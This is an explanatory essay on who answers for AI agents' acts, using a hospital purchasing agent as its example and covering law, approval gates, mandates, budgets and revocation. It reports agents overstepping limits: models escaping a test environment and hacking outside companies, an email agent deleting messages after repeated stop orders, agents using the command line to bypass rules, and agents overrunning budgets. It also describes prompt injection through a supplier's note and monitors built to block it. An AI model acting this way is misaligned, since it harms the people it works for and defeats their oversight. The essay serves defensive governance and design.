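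Under this definition, people who had the power to prevent a harm are responsible for it, even if they did nothing wrong. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a driver brakes lawfully at a yellow light and a lorry that is too heavy to stop hits him from behind. The first driver is responsible because he could have kept going, and the lorry driver is not. Machines can also be responsible under the definition. If an AI agent had the third vote, it could be the only responsible participant, and someone would have to answer in its place. Jiang and Naumov suggest its owner or manufacturer, which still leaves open who should answer.

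### Accountability sinks and moral crumple zones

An organization can also arrange things so that nobody seems to have decided anything. Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), calls such an arrangement an accountability sink. A rule book or computer system determines the decision, the employee who deals with the public cannot change it, and complaints never reach anyone who can. An AI agent would fit this role very well. Naming Ms Okafor achieves little unless complaints reach her. If a nurse who complains about the pumps is told only that "the system ordered them", Ms Okafor may never learn that her limit was a bad one.

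The opposite mistake is to blame whoever was nearest. Elish calls a person a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for a failure they had limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a good test of the idea. Within days, the police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian. The modified Volvo's own emergency braking system did not work while Uber's software was driving. Elish notes that this system would probably have stopped the car in time if it had been working.

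The driver was partly to blame. She was looking down before the crash, and police said she had been streaming a television programme. But she had no control over the braking system, and decades of research show that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in a moment. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber should have had to answer, as publicly as she did, for a design that relied so heavily on her watching the road.

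Formal rules can produce the same result. Under a US aviation regulation, the pilot in command is directly responsible for an aircraft and has final authority over it. But Elish points out that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, its autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. All 228 people on board died. News reports concentrated on the pilots, though Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft. A hospital could similarly conclude that its purchasing agent worked correctly because it respected every limit.

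Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator, as in the Therac-25 case. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and partly because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and mostly American news coverage, so it shows how crumple zones form but not how common they are. It still suggests that an organization should investigate before it tells the public who was at fault.

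### A person to question and a firm to pay

Some people would avoid the risk of scapegoating by holding only the firm answerable. A firm can pay compensation, and it will usually still be there after the people involved have changed jobs. Ms Okafor probably could not repay $180,000, let alone support a patient disabled by a faulty pump. A firm that names an individual may also be tempted to dismiss that person and change nothing else. A manager who fears for her career may hide a problem with an agent instead of reporting it.

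On the other hand, a firm has no memory or conscience of its own. It answers questions through lawyers and press officers, who often know little about the decision and have reasons not to reveal what they do know. Shareholders bear the fines, or perhaps patients do if the firm is a hospital, and the managers who took the risk may have left. A duty to explain in person deters managers more directly. This is part of the thinking behind the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives at financial firms responsible for particular areas of the business.

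The hospital should pay and Ms Okafor should explain. These are separate duties, so neither should be able to fulfil the other's. If she explains badly because the hospital gave her no control over the agent, the chief operating officer should have to explain why she had none.

### What law and official guidance require

Courts and legislators have mostly focused on the firm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded the passenger about C$800. Its decision does not bind other courts. The chatbot only produced text, but the airline's argument seems no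 stronger for an agent that could issue refunds.

California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0 and became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). In an earlier analysis, *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that courts might struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blameworthiness to autonomous systems.

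The bar is narrow, as Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* points out. The California Civil Code still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If Ms Okafor's hospital were in California, a patient could sue the hospital for using the agent and the developer for building the model. The hospital and the developer could still blame each other, though not the agent's autonomy, so the statute leaves the problem of many hands unsolved.

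The EU's AI Act goes further inside the organization. Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to individual people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which nearly puts the three conditions into law. But the duty falls on the deployer, and the article does not make the overseer answerable for harm. Buying hospital supplies is also probably not a high-risk use under the Act. Article 26 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 for many uses.

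Singapore's framework, which IMDA last updated in June 2026, is guidance, not law. Under it, both the organizations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report faults. IMDA also wants organizations to set out outside suppliers' obligations in contracts, and to limit what an agent does if its supplier discloses too little about it.

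IMDA's framework recommends tying each agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department", which is a weakness if a named person must answer for the agent. Only the human user is a person, and a user may have no control over how the agent works.

### When agents leave the test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human had directly instructed them to do it, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into three organizations' systems (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure who was liable.

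These cases are simpler than the pumps in one way, because the company that built the models was also running them and had no customer to share the responsibility. Its staff had authority over the tests and could have stopped them, but they seem not to have known what was happening. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the California Attorney General alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

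That ignorance is a poor excuse if it came from OpenAI's choices about monitoring. The Attorney General argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has yet tested these allegations. But the Attorney General is right to focus on the decision to run the tests this way, since people made that decision even if nobody chose Hugging Face as the target.

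Legal liability is less clear. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on section 1714.46 to block any claim that the agents acted alone. But the hacking law behind the suit applies to those who "knowingly" gain access without permission, and section 1714.46 removes a defence without proving what OpenAI knew. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Cohen and colleagues raise a similar question about federal hacking law, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic also regards liability for autonomous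 AI as unsettled.

Neither suit names an individual. Both are against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and California adds "Does 1–100", a placeholder for defendants it may identify later. Suing the companies makes sense for compensation, but it leaves open who will explain what happened. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for both, requesting $100 million worth of computing power and the agents' complete execution records. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations.

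Whoever approved running those models in that environment with that much monitoring should be the one to explain. Blaming an engineer who only started a test run would make them a moral crumple zone, unless they had ignored a warning. If several people each approved part of the plan and none of them could have stopped it, an executive should have to explain why the company tested dangerous models under a procedure like that.

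## Approval before the act

A person who approves an agent's act can fairly be held answerable for it only if the agent had to wait for the approval and then did what the person approved. A checkpoint should guarantee both conditions, but many approval prompts in today's products don't guarantee either.

### How a checkpoint works

Suppose Ms Okafor's hospital requires approval before every payment. The agent writes a tool call to pay a supplier $45,000 for ten pumps. An ordinary program, the gate, sits between the agent and the bank's payment service. It checks the call against a list of acts that need approval, finds payments on the list, and does not run the call.

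Such a list is easy to write for a tool that only makes payments, but much harder for an agent with hundreds of tools from different suppliers, whose names may not reveal their effects. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, from their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the sorter failed to stop 14% of the tools the ban should have covered. Yan concludes that the sorter is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A hospital would do better to list by hand the few tools that can move money and require approval for any tool that nobody has classified.

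While the payment waits, the agent can do other work, but it must have no other way to pay. If it also knows the password to the hospital's bank account, it can bypass the gate. The gate should therefore hold the payment credentials itself.

The gate then shows Ms Okafor the call it is holding. It should build this display from the stored call, because the agent's description may be wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) makes it a design principle that the approver should see the actual tool, item and recipient, not the agent's paraphrase.

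The gate also has to verify who is replying. Ms Okafor should sign in under her own name and confirm a large payment with something the agent cannot use, such as a security key. If she could approve by clicking a link in an email, an agent with access to her inbox could click it for her. A login that the whole purchasing department shares is nearly as bad, because nobody could show later who had approved the payment.

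Her approval must apply only to this payment. The gate can ensure this by computing a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any detail of the call changes, and storing it with her approval. Just before paying, the gate computes the fingerprint again. If the agent has since altered the amount or the payee, the fingerprints differ, the approval is void and the request goes back to Ms Okafor. Since 2019, EU payment rules have similarly required that the code confirming an online payment be valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. The approval should also expire, and it should work only once so that the agent can't use it to pay the same bill twice.

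Binding is harder when an act refers to something that can change. If Ms Okafor approves sending a file called "order.pdf", the fingerprint has to cover the file's contents as well as its name. Hossain and colleagues cite work on "approval laundering", in which a system executes a different act from the one the user approved.

If Ms Okafor does not reply, the gate should block the payment, perhaps after trying a deputy with the same authority. For reversible acts, Yan suggests a short countdown instead, after which the act goes ahead unless the user cancels it. That seems reasonable for moving a meeting, but a user who misses the countdown has not approved the act, and can answer only for having chosen to treat no reply as consent.

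### An instruction is not a checkpoint

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison reproduced on his blog, but the agent began deleting her email.

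Yue's screenshot shows that she asked from her phone what the agent was doing and then, between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, told it three times to stop. The agent carried on, and one of its commands came with a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue ran to the computer and, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports, killed the agent's processes.

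Yue said her inbox was too big. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software around the model compresses the earlier part, a process called compaction. In Yue's case, compaction lost the instruction to wait. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had succeeded for weeks on a small test inbox. That success was little evidence of how the workflow would handle her real inbox, which was large enough to trigger compaction.

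Yue called it a "rookie mistake", which is fair, but people make it often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 38 of them the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that was missing from that text.

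A gate outside the model would have blocked each deletion until Yue approved it, whatever the agent had forgotten. But Yue didn't even need a gate. She had asked only for suggestions, so she could have given the agent read-only access to her email.

The approval requirement also has to cover every way the agent could perform the act. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an agent could use the computer's command line to do what a rule stopped it from doing with its built-in tools. Some products try to prevent this by blocking dangerous commands, but no list of commands can cover every way to delete a file. A control on the file, mailbox or bank account itself works whichever command the agent uses.

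### Approving a command without seeing its effect

An agent may correctly wait for approval but ask a question that nobody can answer sensibly. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they were tired of the prompts (approval fatigue). In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. Some reports had both problems.

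A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it authorizes whatever that script contains. In another example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex asked the user to approve a dense line of code and offered to stop asking about that kind of edit in future. Few people could say what they were agreeing to, and it would be harsh to hold them answerable for the result as though they had known.

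The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely post about an agent that asked properly and did what it was told. Of the 290 reports, only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 describe demonstrated attacks, and 83 describe weaknesses not shown to have caused harm.

To remedy this, Zhong and colleagues ask the user to approve an agent's effects instead of its commands. Their filesystem, YoloFS, lets the agent work on what look like the real files but stores every change separately. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, altered or deleted, and decides whether to apply the changes to the real files. The agent cannot make that decision itself. YoloFS also prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file, because nobody can undo reading a secret.

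In tests, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and they interrupted the user less.

This works because a filesystem can keep the old version of a file. A bank can't undo a payment that way, but a hospital can come close by letting its agent draft orders that only Ms Okafor can release.

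### What the approver needs to see

Even an exact description of the act is sometimes not enough, because the problem lies in an earlier step. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the invoices the user wanted to keep private.

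Hossain and colleagues tested four approval interfaces on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in all. Each volunteer used one interface to approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent, six of which were legitimate and six of which broke the user's instructions. The simplest interface showed a short description of the act, and the second showed its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but picked out the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in a sentence or two.

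| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. The ledger led to fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but with only 20 people using each interface, the difference could be due to chance. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 out of 30 of those with each interface.

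Even with the ledger, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they refused more of the legitimate ones. That cost matters more outside the experiment, where far fewer than half of requests are likely to be unsafe. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as the volunteers did. Compared with the short description, the ledger would stop about three more unsafe requests and block about 58 more legitimate ones. That would be a good trade for large payments and a terrible one for calendar invitations. (People who rarely see an unsafe request may also pay less attention, so the real figures could be worse.)

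Software can take over some of this work. The ledger relies on a monitor that tracks which files an agent made from which others. Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor to block acts automatically, testing it with agents built on two small language models. Out of 120 attacks, the number that led to harmful acts fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and sending people the cases where it lacks evidence. Because people who rely on its summaries are trusting it to be right, the researchers want every statement in the ledger to link to the events behind it.

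The pump orders show what the monitor would miss. A bare prompt for the third order would say that the agent wants to pay $45,000 for ten infusion pumps. Ms Okafor might well approve that, as she might have approved the two before it. She would be better served by something like this:

> Your instruction was to keep infusion pumps in stock, spending up to $50,000 per order. This order is for 10 pumps at $4,500 each, for a total of $45,000, and includes the supplier's name and bank account. Including this order, the total is 30 pumps for $135,000, in three orders. Recall notices have not been checked.

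When an agent is spending money, the running total is the most important figure to show. A monitor that compared the order with Ms Okafor's instruction would let it through, but she can see at once that $135,000 is not what she meant to spend. She should also see how many pumps the hospital was short of, since thirty might be reasonable after a flood but far too many in an ordinary week.

The line about recalls is different because a record of the agent's steps wouldn't contain a notice the agent never looked up, so someone at the hospital has to decide beforehand that the prompt needs this line. "Not checked" is useful even though it gives her no information about the pumps, because if she approves anyway, she can't later say she assumed someone had checked.

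### One act, a whole plan, or two people

Approving each act separately is practical for four payments but not for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls. It also leaves the approver to notice patterns across requests. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve all 18 actions of a simulated day spent less than two and a half minutes on them in total and approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

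Ms Okafor could instead approve the agent's plan before it starts. She would then see four orders, forty pumps and $180,000 on one screen before the hospital had paid anything. Agents change their plans as they go, so the gate has to compare every later call with the plan and ask her again if the agent tries to use a different supplier or pay a higher price. An ordinary program can do this only if the plan states the supplier, item, quantity and highest price in separate fields, since it cannot reliably compare a payment with a paragraph of prose. A plan that leaves the agent a lot of room to vary these is effectively a mandate.

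For some acts, one person's approval may not be enough. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. The system can produce a match on its own, but the deployer may not act on it unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may work for the same organization, and one may be the person operating the system.

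EU or national lawmakers can lift the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, and these are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm. The rule also does not apply yet, because the EU has adopted the delay to its high-risk rules. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems of this kind.

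The word "separately" matters in Article 14(5) because a second approver who sees only that a colleague has already said yes may add nothing but another signature. The hospital could avoid this by having Ms Okafor confirm that it needs the pumps and an equipment engineer confirm that they are safe. Either could stop the purchase, so there would be no responsibility gap of the kind that Jiang and Naumov found in majority votes, and a patient would know which of them to ask about the recall. Both approvals would have to carry the same fingerprint. Otherwise, the engineer might approve one model of pump and Ms Okafor pay for another.

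Software companies often have a second engineer review a change before it reaches customers. After the December 2025 outage involving its coding agent Kiro, Amazon said its new safeguards included "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems its customers rely on.

Amazon disputes reports that it later went further. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had emailed staff about plans to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. Roytburg adds that Treadwell promised in his note "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements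 for engineers who use AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved such a tool, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

If that is right, a checkpoint on the AI tool's acts would not have helped, because the tool gave advice and a person acted on it. A rule requiring a second engineer to review every change to a critical system, whoever or whatever proposed it, would have covered the case, though the reviewer would also have needed a better source than the same old wiki.

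## Limits set in advance

An agent that places hundreds of orders a month can't wait for Ms Okafor to approve each one. With a mandate, she decides beforehand what the agent may do, and software refuses anything outside those limits. People already delegate to each other this way, such as when a bank gives a trader a limit or a doctor writes a standing order for nurses.

### The fields of a mandate

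Ms Okafor's original instruction contained a purpose and one limit. A fuller mandate for the same job would have eight fields:

| Field | Entry for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep enough infusion pumps in stock to treat the hospital's patients safely |
| Permitted acts | Search catalogues, request quotes, place orders, pay for those orders |
| Counterparties | Suppliers A, B and C |
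| Amount per act | $50,000 per order |
| Total amount | $100,000 in any 30 days, counting orders not yet paid for |
| Expiry | 90 days after Ms Okafor signs |
| Right to sub-delegate | One level: the agent may use sub-agents, but they may not use their own |
| Return to Ms Okafor | If a recall notice covers the model or the recall list is unavailable, if the price is over 10% higher than last time, or if the order would leave more than 15 spare pumps |

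The last field keeps a checkpoint for the cases she thinks are risky. Published designs combine limits and checkpoints in the same way. *The Missing Layer* (2026) specifies a travel-booking agent with a limit on total charges per session, and the user must confirm within 60 seconds any payment above a threshold. The purchasing rules in *SARC* (2026) require approval for orders above €50,000 and a review of first-time suppliers, and they slow the agent down once it has spent €475,000 in 24 hours.

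A hospital can also require more than one signature on the mandate itself. Ibrahim and Li (2026) call this group delegation in *Overlaying Governance*. If an equipment engineer also had to sign the pump mandate, it would be more likely to include a condition about recalls.

### Checking each act

The gate that holds payments for approval can also enforce a mandate. When the agent writes a tool call to order ten pumps for $45,000, the gate looks up the mandate and checks it is still in force. It compares the tool, the supplier and the amount with the permitted values, and adds the amount to what the agent has already spent. If the order breaks a limit, the gate refuses it. If one of the conditions in the mandate's last field applies, the gate holds the order and asks Ms Okafor. Otherwise the order goes out without anyone seeing it.

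Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, built a gateway of this kind. It blocks an act if any part of the agent's authority is missing or unclear, or if it has nowhere to record the act. The checks added almost no delay, taking less than a quarter of a millisecond 99% of the time. However, in tests that mixed everyday tasks with attacks, the agents' task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway blocked every act that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those acts.

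The gate can enforce only the limits it receives. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person. The system records this limit correctly but issues the agent a credential that lets it send any mail to anyone. The mail service finds the credential valid and sends any message the agent submits. A hospital would make the same mistake if it named suppliers A, B and C in the mandate but gave the agent a payment card that works with any merchant.

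### Splitting an order

The original $50,000 cap failed because the software checked each of the four $45,000 orders separately. A lower cap would not have helped, since the agent could have bought the same forty pumps in eight orders of $22,500. An agent might do this without trying to evade the cap, by reordering whenever it finds the shelf empty while the first pumps are still on a truck.

A running total fixes this. Under the new mandate, the first order brings the total to $45,000 and the second to $90,000. The third would bring it to $135,000, so the gate blocks it. The total has to include orders the hospital has not yet paid for. If suppliers allow 30 days to pay, a total that counted only payments would still be zero after all four orders. The total should also cover any 30-day period rather than each calendar month, or the agent could spend $90,000 on 31 March and another $90,000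 on 1 April.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated the problem on a larger scale. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. A price alert made many of them buy at once. Every order passed its own check, but the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the limit. When the agents shared one budget, the company stayed within its limit in every run.

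Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the cap. The separate checks let all of it through, while the shared budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces. That is more than $250,000 because the budget charged each purchase only for the part the company might fail to recover, about half. These results depend on charging the right amount. When the researchers set the charges at half the proper level, the company went over its limit in 32% of runs, and the budget's own figures did not show it.

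A shared budget also blocks useful purchases. In the simulation, the budget let through only 14% of the rush, and once it was spent, ordinary orders had to wait for it to refill. If Ms Okafor needs the extra pumps, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design allows a separate, recorded exception that leaves the ordinary limit unchanged. This suits named accountability because the exception is her decision about a particular purchase.

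### Several agents spending at once

Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $45,000, has $55,000 left, and sends two sub-agents to different suppliers. Both check the total at the same moment, see that a $45,000 order fits, and place one. Together they spend $90,000, which is $35,000 more than was left, although each check was correct when it ran.

The gate can prevent this by reserving money before each purchase. It checks the remaining budget and sets aside $45,000 for the first order in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The second sub-agent then finds only $10,000 left and has to stop. The gate records the reserved money as spent if the first order succeeds, or releases it if the supplier rejects the order.

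*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, mostly by running up bills for the language models they use. Khan then reproduced the race between sub-agents. The sub-agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected running total, but never with any of three protected versions, one of which was an ordinary counter that only one sub-agent could use at a time.

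Capable agents may exceed a shared limit even when they can see the running total. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents 20 commands to share. With no count or enforcement, the team went over the limit in all five runs, using between 57 and 72 commands. When the agents could see a live count, they used far fewer but still went over in four runs out of five. When the software refused the 21st command, the team stayed within the limit in every run and made about as much progress on the task. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for one agent and 6 for another also worked. Five runs per version is a small sample, but the result agrees with Khan's. In an earlier trial, Heng's guard had made no difference because it counted something other than the commands.

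Reservations are harder to manage when the supplier's system times out, because the order may or may not have gone through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) recommends keeping the money reserved while the outcome is uncertain. A retry should also carry the original order number, so that the supplier can recognize a duplicate. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. If it splits the order or switches to another supplier, the order numbers no longer match, and the hospital could end up with both purchases.

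### Passing authority down a chain

Attenuation is the rule that authority passed down a chain can shrink but never grow. The table shows a three-link chain from the hospital to a sub-agent that places orders.

| Link | Grant | Authority that results |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital to Ms Okafor | Any medical equipment from suppliers A to D, $250,000 a month | The same |
| Ms Okafor to the purchasing agent | Infusion pumps from suppliers A, B and C, $100,000 in any 30 days | The same, since all of it lies within her own authority |
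| Purchasing agent to the sub-agent | Infusion pumps and heart monitors from suppliers B and E, $45,000 | Infusion pumps from supplier B, $45,000 |

The purchasing agent tried to pass on more than it had, so the gate removed the heart monitors and supplier E. Muruaga writes the rule for combining two grants as

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

R stands for the resources an agent may use, A for the kinds of act, D for the kinds of data, and X for forbidden combinations of acts. A sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear in both grants, but it is subject to the prohibitions in either. The gate has to do this calculation because an agent that has been misled might get it wrong. If an attacker then takes over the sub-agent, the most they can do is buy $45,000 worth of pumps from supplier B.

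Spending limits need an extra rule. If the purchasing agent gave two sub-agents $100,000 each, neither sub-agent's limit would exceed the purchasing agent's, but together they could spend twice that amount. To prevent this, *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, deducts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could have handed over minus $1,000 and ended up with $1,000 more. The developers fixed this in the next version.

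### Withdrawing a mandate

Inside one hospital, the gate can look up the mandate before every act, so if Ms Okafor hears about the first order and withdraws the mandate, the revocation takes effect at the agent's next tool call. In Ibrahim and Li's system, the check also covers the authority of the person at the start of the chain. If the hospital took away Ms Okafor's own authority to buy equipment, her agent would lose it too.

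Some systems instead give the agent a token, a signed pass that a service can verify without looking anything up. This is faster, but the token works until it expires or the service learns that someone has revoked it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of around five minutes, after which the agent has to request a new one. *VERA* (2026) gives a formula for how many acts can slip through in the meantime:

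rate of acts × (token lifetime + time for the news to spread).

If an agent places two orders a minute, its token lasts five minutes and revocation is delayed by one minute, it could place 2 × (5 + 1) = 12 more orders, worth $540,000 at $45,000 each. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential, which limits the harm if revocation comes late. A cap on total spending has the same effect.

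Revocation also doesn't stop acts already under way. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the obvious ways to stop an agent are not enough. Cancelling its task may only send the agent a request to stop. Shutting down its program leaves orders waiting in other systems, and revoking its token leaves it with any other credentials it has obtained. In their tests, a scheduled act still went through after a cancellation. The system stopped it only when the service due to carry it out also refused acts under the old authority. Ms Okafor should therefore phone the supplier as well.

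An expiry date ends permissions that nobody remembers to revoke, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a credential can outlast the task it was for. If Ms Okafor wrote a mandate to equip a new ward, it should end when the ward has its pumps. Making her renew it every day would be worse, because people who face constant renewal requests start granting broad permissions to avoid the requests.

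### Permitted acts, forbidden results

Software can enforce every limit in a mandate and still allow something the mandate's author would not have wanted. The gate can compare a supplier with a list, but it cannot tell whether a purchase helps to treat patients safely. Muruaga says explicitly that the gateway does not judge whether a permitted act is the right one. Someone has to turn the purpose into conditions that software can test, such as the one about recalls. Ms Okafor will miss some of these conditions. Her mandate, for example, would still let the agent buy pumps that don't fit the hospital's tubing.

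Acts that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. Suppose the hospital lets the agent pay suppliers and, to save clerical work, update their bank details. The agent could then change supplier B's account number and pay $45,000 to a stranger, with the approved supplier's name still on the order. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but no one should have both. Muruaga gives the example of an agent that can read confidential documents and send email outside the company. The agent need not be malicious. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), for example, mentions one agent reading a file and another copying its contents into a chat window.

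Muruaga's gateway records the kinds of action an agent has taken and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. With a full list of combinations, it stopped all 544 attempts to steal data in one set of tests. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded, so a list like this protects a hospital only against combinations that somebody thought of. The gateway also keeps no record from one session to the next, so an agent could read a document in one session and send it in the next.

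### When users write the rules

All of this assumes somebody writes a good mandate. In August 2026 Yan tested what happens when ordinary people write the rules. In the study, 113 American adults who did not work in software each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

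One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed eight actions itself and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreaches. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

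| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaches blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaches approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (plausible range 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, though that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over a single day. People in all three groups said they felt in control.

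The rules were weak because most of them left the decision to a person when the agent asked. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The rule-writers' agents overreached 148 times. A person had approved 133 of these actions when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

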